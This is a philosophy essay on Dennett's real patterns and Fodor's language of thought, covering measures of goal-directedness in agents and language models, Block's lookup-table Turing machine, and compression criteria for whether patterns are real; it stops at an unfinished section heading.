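### Beliefs that nobody has rehearsed

Dennett points out that even if everything the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus taught about physics was false, nearly all of Democritus's beliefs would still have been true. He also knew where his home was, how to choose sandals and a vast number of other ordinary things. He can't have put more than a few of these into words. Someone taking the intentional stance attributes them to him anyway, because they mattered to him and he had every chance to learn them.

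We can check the consequences of such attributions. A woman who walks across a room believes that the floor will hold her, although the sentence has probably never occurred to her. If someone tells her that the boards are rotten, she will stop. Dennett accepted that people also have attitudes to particular sentences. He called these attitudes opinions and described them as, roughly, bets that a sentence is true. He thought philosophers were wrong to model all belief on opinions.

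Several people who read a draft of *Real Patterns* concluded that beliefs of this kind could not cause anything, since a pattern in what someone does seems unable to make them do it. Dennett answered with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing its colour or lettering will make much less difference than changing what passers-by take it to mean. Scientists ordinarily find out what causes what by varying one thing at a time like this, and Dennett saw no reason to use a stricter test for beliefs.

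This is a good reply to anyone who says that beliefs make no difference, because it relies on more than prediction. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand doesn't bring one on. Translating the sign into Japanese, however, would probably fill the restaurant in Tokyo. The example doesn't show how a belief produces its effects in a particular person, so a realist who wants to know that will still look inside the head.

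### Putting numbers on the intentional stance

Dennett never said how to measure whether the intentional stance works better than the alternatives. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way of doing so. They describe a device by how it responds to each input and an agent by the goal it pursues, and then ask which kind of description better predicts what a system does. If M_d is the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions give to it, and the two start out equally likely, then by Bayes' rule

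P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device sets the triangle's next move based on its previous move and what is in front of it. There are 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible devices. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some proportion of errors.

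Their scores are logarithms of probabilities, so we can convert them into the number of bits an ideal code would need to record the moves. We can then compare that number with Dennett's bit map, which here takes two bits per move.

| What the triangle did | Moves | Bit map | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 25 | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Took a slow route to the blue balloon | 66 | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
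| Moved at random | 100 | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

When the triangle runs in circles, describing it as an agent takes more bits than the bit map, so by Dennett's criterion there is no pattern of goal-seeking in its behaviour. When it takes the slow route to the balloon, the device and agent descriptions are both shorter than the bit map, and the agent description is the shortest. In another run, the triangle goes straight to a balloon, and describing its movement takes 26 bits if it is treated as a device and 16 if it is treated as an agent. That difference makes the odds about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent.

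The random moves show a weakness in the method. Neither description is shorter than the bit map, but the formula still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it compares only those two options. The result also depends on which agents are on the list. In one run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. It looked like a device when the agents on the list had to keep a single goal, and like an agent when they could switch goals. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their probability subjective.

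They also found that counting bits isn't enough to tell agents from devices if any program may count as a device. Adding a planning routine to the program then turns any agent into a device, and the fixed number of bits this adds matters less the longer the behaviour goes on. They suggest a measure that penalises computing time as well. The chess player in the Game of Life shows why computing time matters, since taking the intentional stance towards it mainly saves calculation.

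MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the comparison with devices and asked how much better than chance one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a given goal. They didn't want to assume that it pursues the goal perfectly. So for every level of success, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves that level, and use whichever of these predicts the system best. If q(D) is the probability that this prediction gives to the decision D, and there are n options, then for a single decision

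goal-directedness = E[log q(D)] − log(1/n)

where E means the average over what the system actually does.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction then gives the cheese side a probability of 80 per cent, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. In bits these scores are 0.28 and 1, and 0.28 bits is also what an ideal code saves per dot on bar code with 20 per cent noise. In this simple case, how strongly the mouse seeks cheese is just how much a record of its choices can be compressed by assuming that it wants cheese.

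A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure shows only that the mouse's relation to the cheese isn't accidental. The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect, and it falls as a goal becomes easier to reach, since success is then weaker evidence of trying.

The problem with the lectern recurs when we decide which goals a system may be given. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score if its goal can be to do exactly what it does. They avoid this by considering only goals about the results of actions, not the actions themselves. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove more generally that, within their framework, every system can be interpreted as pursuing some goal in the light of some beliefs, although the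 interpretation may be trivial and is usually not the only one. The existence of an interpretation therefore isn't enough to show that a system has beliefs, and Dennett needs his requirement that it predict something we didn't already know. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, had proposed a test that doesn't depend on prediction. A system passes if its physical workings are consistent with updating beliefs and acting on them rationally.

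Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their cases are not very damaging. In one, there is no cheese on the grid, so every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and the score is zero whether the mouse wants it or not. But the score measures evidence, and here there is none. A better objection is that watching the mouse won't tell us whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, or whether it wants to eat it now or keep it for later. They also show that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable when two mice must each guess what the other will do. They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of this, since he claimed only that the fit was objective.

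Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to language models. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't really trying, and the score for the mouse doesn't distinguish the two. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) first tested models on each part of a task, such as estimating the height of a block from unreliable measurements. They used the results to calculate how well each model would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. They then placed its actual result on a scale from 0 (random performance) to 1 (the calculated level). Most of the models, which dated from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

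Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate small mazes. In one test they added a key that opened nothing, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its inefficient moves took it towards the key. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's activations, and recovered a rough map of where the model was and where it was going. Its moves broadly fitted this map. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to judge a system's goals, partly because a system with one goal may act as if it had another when that is useful.

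Behaviour can still reveal a lot about an agent's beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes an agent that has to choose between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. If we vary how common the condition is and note when the agent changes its choice, we can calculate how effective it believes each treatment is. Levine describes a theorem that extends this to much more complicated situations. If an agent keeps choosing well when its environment changes in many different ways, its choices determine an approximate model of what causes what. This works only if we know what the agent wants. Otherwise, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. Someone who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and expect rain, or want shade and expect sun. Levine adds that the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent has such a model inside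 it in any form, which was the question that mattered to Fodor.

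## Why did Fodor think beliefs must be inner sentences?

Fodor agreed with Dennett that people predict one another very well by attributing beliefs and desires. But he also thought that beliefs cause actions and further beliefs in ways that make sense, and that only one known kind of mechanism could work like that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he introduced this mechanism in a 1975 book. Fodor (1987) restated the view in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, which Dennett reviewed.

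Fodor began by asking what a scientific theory must contain if it is to vindicate folk psychology. He required states that are true or false (or, for desires, fulfilled or frustrated), that have causes and effects, and that behave more or less as common sense supposes. How much of common sense has to survive? "Some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference," he wrote. His own theory puts three conditions on belief:

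- To believe something is to have an inner symbol that means it, and to have that symbol in a particular role.
- The symbol has parts, and the same parts recur in the symbols for other thoughts.
- The symbol produces its effects through its form.

To explain the first condition, Fodor borrowed a shorthand from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. Someone who believes that it will rain has a symbol with that meaning in their "belief box", and someone who hopes for rain has the same symbol in their "hope box". The boxes stand for the different effects a symbol can have, not for places in the brain. For example, a farmer who believes that it will rain may leave the crops unwatered, while one who only hopes for rain may water them. For the third condition, Fodor compared a symbol to a key, whose shape determines which locks it will open.

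In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagined an instrument, the "syntactoscope", that would detect these symbols in a brain by their form alone. If Fodor is right, a well-tuned syntactoscope would show the pattern we see in people's behaviour, but more clearly. For example, if a passenger hopes that her train is late and then learns that it is, the instrument would show one string of symbols change roles, from a hope to a belief. It wouldn't show that the string was about a train. Fodor needed a separate theory for that, and he tried to explain a symbol's meaning by the things in the world that cause it.

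### From useful talk to inner causes

Fodor's first argument starts from how well folk psychology works. Someone telephones to invite him to lecture, he says "I'll be at your airport on Thursday", and on Thursday he arrives and his host is there to meet him. Anyone could have predicted this from the rule that people generally do what they say they'll do. Fodor pointed out that we can't state this rule without psychological terms. Even "word" is a psychological term, because no acoustic property is shared by all utterances of a word. Similarly, no single movement counts as avoiding a fire, because how a child has to move depends on where the child and the fire are.

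Dennett had made much the same point with his stockbroker example, so it can't settle their disagreement. Dennett (1988), *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, complained that none of Fodor's opponents had denied that we need to talk about beliefs in practice. He hadn't seen an argument that this need implies concrete structures in the head. In his chapter, Fodor says only that we don't know how to give up the attitudes and so had better try to hold on to them. He concedes in a note that a theory could be both indispensable and false.

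Dennett was friendlier to Fodor's view as a research strategy. He compared it with early genetics, in which biologists treated genes as separate items spelled out in DNA. This was an oversimplification, but working from it led them to discover the underlying mechanisms and learn where it was wrong. Psychologists could likewise try out inner sentences and fall back on instrumentalism if the details didn't fit.

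Fodor also wanted to know what sort of thing could both have a meaning and cause behavior, and how its effects could fit its meaning so well. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father, for example, is true, and it also makes him treat his mother badly. Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign shows that we can establish that beliefs have effects without looking inside anyone's head, but it doesn't explain how they have them.

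### How a machine can follow an argument

The fit is closest when one belief leads to another. Hamlet believes that somebody killed his father because he believes that Claudius did, and the first belief follows logically from the second. In logical notation, Fa entails ∃x(Fx), which means that if a particular thing is F, then something is F. In Fodor's other example, Sherlock Holmes explains how he solved "The Speckled Band". He reports the thoughts that led him to suspect a snake, and those thoughts are also good reasons for Watson to agree. Thinking would do us little good if the causes of our beliefs weren't often also reasons for them.

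Earlier psychologists had explained trains of thought by association, in which one idea leads to another because the two have occurred together. Association may explain why salt makes people think of pepper, but it doesn't explain why people who start with true beliefs so often arrive at other true beliefs.

Fodor thought that the invention of computers had solved the problem. For example, "P and Q" implies "P". A machine can apply this rule to "It is raining and the shop is shut" by finding the "and" and deleting it and everything after it. The machine doesn't use the meanings of the words, but if the original sentence was true, so is "It is raining". Logicians have found rules of this kind for many inferences, and a machine can follow them by responding only to the shapes of symbols.

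English isn't ideal for the purpose. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) point out that "John and Mary are friends" doesn't imply "John are friends". They conclude that either the inner code has a tidier grammar than English or its rules are subtler than those of textbook logic.

The argument shows that a purely physical process can follow logic, which had been a puzzle, but it doesn't show that brains work this way. Fodor said that every other available theory of mental processes was known to be false, so his case depended partly on which rival theories existed in 1987. He also admitted that he couldn't explain how people arrive at the particular good ideas they have, such as new scientific theories.

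Dennett suggested instead that evolution and learning could give us brains that mostly follow good rules without containing them, just as wings conform to aerodynamics. But wings only have to work in air, while people apply the rule about "and" to subjects their distant ancestors never thought about, such as inflation and neutrinos. A brain that can do this must treat thoughts on unrelated subjects alike because they have the same logical form. Selection may explain why we have such brains, but it doesn't explain how they work, and inner symbols would explain that.

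### John loves Mary, and Mary loves John

The argument from productivity is that people can think indefinitely many thoughts with a finite brain, so they must build their thoughts from reusable parts. Suppose that someone's inner code has ten names, ten relations such as "loves", and one rule for putting a relation between two names. These twenty symbols are enough for 1,000 thoughts. If the person can also put "Mary thinks that" in front of each thought, using any of the ten names, they can have 10,000 more, and each further layer adds ten times as many as the one before.

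Critics replied that nobody has indefinitely many thoughts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who developed neural network models of the mind in the 1980s, pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory. People do better with more time or a pencil and paper, and they easily follow the long sentences in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. But Fodor and Pylyshyn chose not to rely on productivity, because they had another argument that assumed less.

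The second argument is from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think certain others. Someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. If they understand "John loves Mary", they also understand "Mary loves John".

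Grammar explains why. "John loves Mary" consists of a name, a verb and another name. Anyone who knows these three words and the rule for combining them can form four sentences, including "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Since each word means the same thing in all four, anyone who understands one sentence can work out the others. (Idioms are an exception. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't tell you that the man who kicked the bucket is dead.)

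*Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* identifies the essential premise for extending the argument from sentences to thoughts, which is that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses. If so, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and the simplest explanation is again that the two thoughts have the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals without language. They were prepared to bet that any animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square.

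They aimed this argument at connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them and doesn't use structured symbols. A network might represent John's love for Mary with three features, "John as lover", "loving" and "Mary as loved". But if the features have no parts, "John as lover" is no more related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle", so a network could have "John as lover" and lack "John as loved". *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a language of thought out of network units, they have no alternative to Fodor's theory. To escape the dilemma, they would have to explain systematicity without a language of thought.

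Systematicity concerns what people can think, not what they believe. Someone can believe that John loves Mary and be sure that Mary doesn't love John. The argument therefore supports Fodor's second condition, that thoughts have recurring parts, much better than it supports the first. Thoughts could have recurring parts even if the brain contained no separate symbol for most of a person's beliefs.

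Fodor put his arguments for a language of thought in an appendix to his book. In his review, Dennett said that even an instrumentalist could recast them all, but he didn't show how. One way would be to treat systematicity as a real pattern in what people can do. Twenty symbols and a rule describe the 1,000 thoughts in the example much more briefly than a full list would. Fodor could accept this and still ask why people's abilities have such a short description. A good answer is that their thoughts are built from symbols according to a rule.

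### The queen that came out early

A designer of chess programs once criticized a rival's program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to an opponent, who could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from other things the program did. If the designer's remark was true, the program had an attitude without the matching symbol, which Fodor's first condition rules out.

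Fodor quoted the example in *Psychosemantics* and rejected two easy replies to it. The first was to treat the program's attitude like someone's belief in a theorem they have never considered but would accept if they saw the proof. Fodor accepted that such a person has only a disposition to produce the symbol. But the chess program already plays by its principle, so its attitude isn't a matter of what it would do in other circumstances.

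The second was to suppose that the program contains more detailed rules that add up to bringing the queen out early. This may be true, but it doesn't have to be, because engineers can build any rule into a machine's circuits instead of writing it down, and they have to build in some. Fodor took this point from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise, which shows that a written rule of inference does nothing unless something applies it. A computer that only had its rules written down would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the rules on it.

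So Fodor revised the condition. Chemists say that water is H₂O, even though the water in the Charles River contains other things. They treat pure water as the core case and explain the river water in terms of it. Likewise, for Fodor, the core cases of belief are thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process, and only these require a symbol. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation." The chess program has to represent the positions it considers because it calculates with them, but it doesn't need to represent a rule about the queen because it never uses one.

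The revision also deals with symbols that don't correspond to any belief. When people tie their shoes, their brains may send detailed instructions to each finger, but nobody would say that people believe these instructions. Fodor thought it would be astounding if common sense had drawn its boundaries exactly where science does.

This reply is reasonable, and it makes the theory easier to test, because we can read a chess program's code and check whether consulting a certain rule is one of its steps. But the reply also weakens the argument from the success of folk psychology. The designer's remark predicts the program's play very well, yet Fodor agrees that the program has no matching symbol. So successful prediction is not enough to show that a symbol exists, even in the cases he counts as core.

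It also leaves him with an awkward choice about ordinary beliefs. A woman walks across a room partly because she believes the floor will hold her, though she has never thought about it. Fodor said that merely dispositional beliefs play no causal role in actual mental processes. He must therefore say either that her brain represents the floor's strength as she walks, or that this belief isn't one of the causes of her walking. The first may be true, but common sense gives no reason to expect it, and the second contradicts an explanation most people would accept.

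### Right behaviour, wrong insides

The chess program seems to have an attitude without the inner structure that Fodor required. Other examples are a problem for Dennett, because in them something behaves just like a believer but hardly anyone would call it one.

The best known is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all the ones in which the second speaker replies sensibly, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each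 new message, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it always replies sensibly.

In *Sense and Content* (1983), Christopher Peacocke extends the idea to a whole body. He imagines a marionette that looks human but is controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer has a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do, given each possible history and current situation. The marionette seems mindless because of the list, not the distance, since a brain that controlled its body by radio could still belong to a believer.

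Block was arguing against behaviourism about intelligence, and didn't mention Dennett's theory of belief. But Dennett had written that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. During the test, we could predict the machine's replies by treating it as Aunt Bertha, so Dennett's claim, taken literally, implies that the machine is a believer.

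Dennett could reply that no such machine could exist. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. Even if the programmers saved space by arranging the conversations as a tree, with only one reply stored for each message, the tree would have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches if the judge wrote half of the sentences.

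Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. This is a fair answer to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to reply sensibly, since one conceivable exception refutes a definition. If Dennett meant only that everything we will actually meet that behaves like a believer is one, Block's machine is not a counterexample, because its list of replies would be too long to build. But then Dennett hasn't answered the question of what makes something a believer.

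A better reply is that the machine does nothing to compress the conversations it stores. In this respect its list resembles Dennett's bit map. If the programmers had filled the list with gibberish, the machine would have followed it in the same way. Yet the list is highly compressible, because a good enough description of Aunt Bertha would let us regenerate her side of it. Unlike a person, who can think of new replies with a brain of ordinary size, the machine has all of its replies written out in advance.

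But this reply depends on something inside the machine. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if it allows the data to be compressed, and the machine's replies can be compressed just as well as a real person's. Block considered a similar proposal, based on the view of the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that an intelligent system must avoid an explosion in the number of possibilities it searches. He pointed out that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion, because they judge intelligence partly by how a system produces its behaviour.

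Dennett can accept this because he already held that belief requires a great deal of internal organisation, and denied only that it requires a separate part for each belief. Block allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. So Block's example is a problem for anyone who thinks behaviour alone is enough, but it isn't evidence for inner sentences.

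The machine is full of sentences and selects them purely by their form, but it fails Fodor's second condition because it doesn't build its replies from reusable parts. It resembles someone using the phrase book in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. We could delete every conversation in which the judge says that Mary loves John without affecting those in which the judge says that John loves Mary.

Dennett could also say that the intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers. Block says this too, and compares the machine with someone who knows nothing about chess but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The programmers' intelligence explains why the replies make sense in any realistic case. But this answer is incomplete because, as Block notes, it is logically possible for the right list to come into existence by chance.

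*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One obvious difference in behaviour is that the machine can produce no more replies once the hour is over. But the programmers could make the list longer, and Block points out that no human being could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

### Six marks of a language of thought

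Fodor often argued as if his theory were the only one available. In *The best game in town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023) argue more modestly that a language of thought explains more of the evidence than any rival. They accept that the mind probably uses many kinds of representation, including images and maps.

They also accept that a language isn't the only thing with recurring parts. A map that shows a church north of a pub uses symbols that could equally show the pub north of the church. So they needed a more specific account of what makes a representation resemble a sentence, and proposed six marks:

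- It has separate parts for separate things. You can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and keep the rest, but in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Its parts keep their identity when they change roles. "John" is the same symbol whether he loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
- It applies a predicate to a subject, as in "John smokes", to make something true or false. Maps and pictures can be more or less accurate, but they often, perhaps always, lack this structure.
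- It includes symbols for logical words such as "not", "and", "or" and "if".
- The mind can use it in reasoning automatically, without putting anything into English or any other natural language.
- It can be abstract. A symbol can stand for bottles in general without representing any particular shape or colour.

A representation doesn't need all six marks, and perhaps none is necessary. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think that the marks tend to occur together, so finding some should make the others more likely. Their view is harder to refute with a single experiment than Fodor's conditions are, but if psychologists kept finding one or two of the marks without the rest, there would be little reason to think that the marks belong to a single kind of code.

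They deliberately look for evidence where thought seems least like language, drawing on computer models of cognition and research into how people perceive objects, how infants and animals reason, and how adults make quick, automatic judgements. This is a harder test than studying how people understand sentences, where a sentence-like code would be less surprising. But the visual system's way of tracking an object isn't a belief, and neither are the instructions for tying a shoelace. Such evidence could show that brains use a language of thought without showing that each belief is a sentence in it.

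In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, the psychologist Gary Lupyan (2023) replied that three of the marks (separate parts, independence from roles and logical symbols) fit human thinking poorly. He thinks the hypothesis is a better description of how people ought to think than of how they do think. He wrote that if this was the strongest case that would fit in an article, the case is "rather weak". Hartshorne and three co-authors were more sympathetic. They agreed that language-like representations are part of the best explanation of the mind, but argued that we can't understand these representations in isolation from the other parts.

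Someone could also accept all the evidence and treat the language of thought as a useful approximation to processes that don't quite have the six marks. Fodor would then face a version of his dispute with Dennett, over whether the inner symbols are real or only a good way of describing what the brain does.

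## Is compressibility enough to make a pattern real?

By Dennett's criterion, data contain a real pattern if at least one description of them is shorter than the bit map. This determines whether there is a pattern to find, but Suñé and Martínez point out that it doesn't determine whether a particular candidate is one. The difference matters more for beliefs than for black squares, because two people who disagree about what a friend believes will usually agree that there is some order in what she does, and they want to know whose account of it is right.

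### Endless ways to split the data

The philosopher of science James McAllister thinks that no criterion can separate real patterns from the rest. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, treats a pattern as one part of a sum. If E is the data and A is a pattern, then

E = A + R_A

where R_A is the remainder, which scientists usually call noise. Nothing in the arithmetic restricts the choice of A. We could subtract another pattern, B, and get a different remainder, and so on without end. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

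Here is a string of 32 binary digits, with spaces to make it easier to read:

0101 0111 0101 0001 0111 0101 0111 0101

We can split it in either of these ways, among many others.

| Pattern | Remainder (1 marks an error) | Errors | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01, sixteen times | 0000 0010 0000 0100 0010 0000 0010 0000 | 4 | 22 bits |
| 0111, eight times | 0010 0000 0010 0110 0000 0010 0000 0010 | 6 | 29 bits |

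The seventh digit is an error if the pattern is 01, but not if it is 0111. Both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, which takes 32 bits. (The lengths include the digits to repeat and an efficient list of the errors, but not the instruction to repeat.)

There are more than four billion splits, one for every string of 32 digits. Someone could toss a coin 32 times and call the result the pattern. But that pattern would take 32 bits to state and typically get half the digits wrong, so the full description would come to about 66 bits. Dennett's criterion therefore excludes it, along with nearly all the others. So the number of possible splits doesn't by itself show that the criterion is too easy to meet.

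McAllister's main argument is that a saving in bits is the wrong kind of evidence for whether a pattern corresponds to something in the world. Scientists often accept several such patterns in the same data. For example, the sea surface is about twenty kilometres further from the centre of the Earth at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because gravity is uneven, and about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, because of local conditions such as tides and currents. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise.

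McAllister sets two conditions for any test that would separate patterns like these from bogus ones. The test can't assume in advance what the world contains, and it can't depend on our choices, such as a rule that a pattern may have no more than 10 per cent noise. He argues that compression fails as a test because it depends on how noisy the data are. Suppose something in the world causes a pattern P, and P gives the shortest description of an experiment's results. We could repeat the experiment with different interference, chosen so that another pattern, Q, gives the shortest description. Compression would then favour Q over P, even though nothing in the world corresponds to Q.

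Dennett planned to reply to every chapter of the book that contains this argument, but he died before he could, according to the University of Arizona interview with Millhouse. He would probably have said that P is real in one set of data and hidden in the other, as bar code is in frames A and F. Q is also a problem for the example, because very few random strings have a description that saves even ten bits. If Q saves a hundred, it is almost certainly not there by luck. And if the experimenters chose the interference to make Q fit, their choice caused Q.

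McAllister also argues that all patterns are real. The world causes everything in the data, he says, so it must cause any part we pick out, including the noise. In his example, astronomers studying starlight ignored the lines that ozone in the Earth's atmosphere added to their records. Elizabeth Griffin later used those lines to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

This shows that noise often contains other patterns, but not that every way of splitting the data corresponds to something real. A bank balance of £10 equals £1,000 minus £990, but it doesn't follow that anyone paid in £1,000. Similarly, if we subtract a series of coin tosses from some data, the remainder must contain the same tosses to cancel them out. The objection is more serious when several patterns all save bits, as 01 and 0111 do, and most attempts to improve on Dennett's criterion address these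 cases.

### Patterns that predict new data

A pattern is projectible if it still predicts when we apply it to data that we didn't use to find it. Dennett already relied on this when he had Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. James Ladyman and Don Ross made it part of the definition in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Suñé and Martínez quote the definition, which counts a pattern as real if and only if it meets two conditions:

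- It is projectible.
- Some model of it tells us something about at least one pattern, D, and encodes this with less logical depth than D's bit map has. In addition, no device that physics allows could project D by using a different real pattern whose logical depth is lower than the candidate's.

The logical depth of a string is the number of steps its shortest program takes to print it. To project D is to calculate it in full from something else. The condition about other patterns is meant to enforce what Suñé and Martínez call the non-redundancy principle, that we should recognise all and only the patterns we need to reconstruct the data completely.

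Suppose the source of our 32 digits keeps producing more. If 01 continues to get about one digit in eight wrong, and 0111 about three in sixteen, both patterns are projectible, because they do better than guessing, which would get half the digits wrong. The coin-toss pattern would do no better than guessing. But 0111 does better only because of the digits on which it agrees with 01. The two patterns differ on eight of the 32 digits, and 0111 is right about only three of those, so it seems to be of little use to anyone who already has 01.

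McAllister doesn't think prediction can separate real patterns from unreal ones either. Any pattern will appear in new data with some amount of noise, so he takes "not projectible" to mean that the noise has gone up. He says this shows only that the pattern is noisier than we thought, and that calling it unreal would impose an arbitrary limit. But his definition of "projectible" is too strict. If bar code had 25 per cent noise in one frame and 27 per cent in the next, Jones would still get rich by betting on it. The limit that matters is the error rate of guessing, which isn't set by convention.

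He also asks us to imagine a final dataset that contains every observation scientists will ever make. There would be no new data left to predict, and he argues that the order in which people found the patterns would surely be irrelevant to which of them are real. He seems right about the order, but we could still find a pattern in one half of the data and test it on the other. Description length has a similar effect without dividing the data, because a pattern made to fit every accident takes a lot of bits to state.

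In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman adds a requirement that scientists rely on in practice. Scientists become confident that something exists when different kinds of measurement agree about it. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain evidence from rocks and fossils, but accepted them only after surveys of magnetism on the ocean floor. The physicist Jean Perrin convinced the last doubters about atoms by showing that several unrelated methods of counting them gave the same number. Ladyman points out that the Game of Life is misleading here because the cells are the only evidence for a glider. Beliefs are more like atoms, since what a woman says, what she buys and how she answers a stranger's question can all be evidence that she expects a hurricane.

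### The string with padding

McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross's definition allows only one real pattern in any dataset, because the most economical pattern disqualifies the others. Suñé and Martínez object that it allows far too many, and they seem to be right. One pattern disqualifies another only if it is enough to reconstruct the data in full, and short patterns in noisy data almost never are.

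They prove their point with a simplified version of the definition that uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, in place of logical depth. K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D if it has P as an input. On this version, P is real if there is some D such that

- K(D|P) < K(D), so that P carries information about D, and
- there is no Q with K(D|Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P), so that nothing simpler than P is enough to give the whole of D.

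They then join three random 200-megabyte strings into a 600-megabyte string A, and let the dataset D be two copies of A. A program given A as input needs only about 54 more bytes to print D, so A is clearly a real pattern. The first 200 megabytes of A, which they call A1, should count as well, since finding that A1 occurs twice in D would be a discovery. But a program given A1 still needs about 400 more megabytes to print D.

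If we add 200 megabytes of random digits to the end of A1, the longer string contains exactly as much information about D as A1 does, and half of it is useless. But at 400 megabytes it is still shorter than anything that could reproduce D, so it is real under the definition. We can pad any real pattern this way if it is short enough to leave room.

Suñé and Martínez propose a different test. They call a pattern Q dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

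K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

In other words, P is simpler than Q, and someone who has P gains nothing by also having Q. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and isn't dispensable for that dataset. The padded string fails this test because A1 is simpler and carries the same information.

This removes the padding but leaves a great many patterns. The first 199 megabytes of A1, for example, aren't dispensable, because no simpler string contains the same information. The same is true of nearly every other long stretch of A, and A has about 180 million billion of them, counting only those that begin and end on a whole byte. Suñé and Martínez accept long stretches as real, but it is hard to see how this fits the non-redundancy principle, because someone who has A doesn't need any of these stretches.

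They have a good reason to allow patterns that reproduce only part of a dataset, since scientists hardly ever find one that reproduces all of it. For example, geneticists study stretches of DNA where the letters C and G occur next to each other unusually often, but nobody could reconstruct a genome from a list of these stretches. Beliefs are also partial patterns. If we know that a woman expects a hurricane, we can predict that she will board up her windows, but not what she will have for lunch.

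Suñé and Martínez also admit that anyone can make a random string count as real by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but leave open what qualifies. So their definition depends on a choice of data, while McAllister wanted a test that depends on no choices.

### Wallace's test of usefulness

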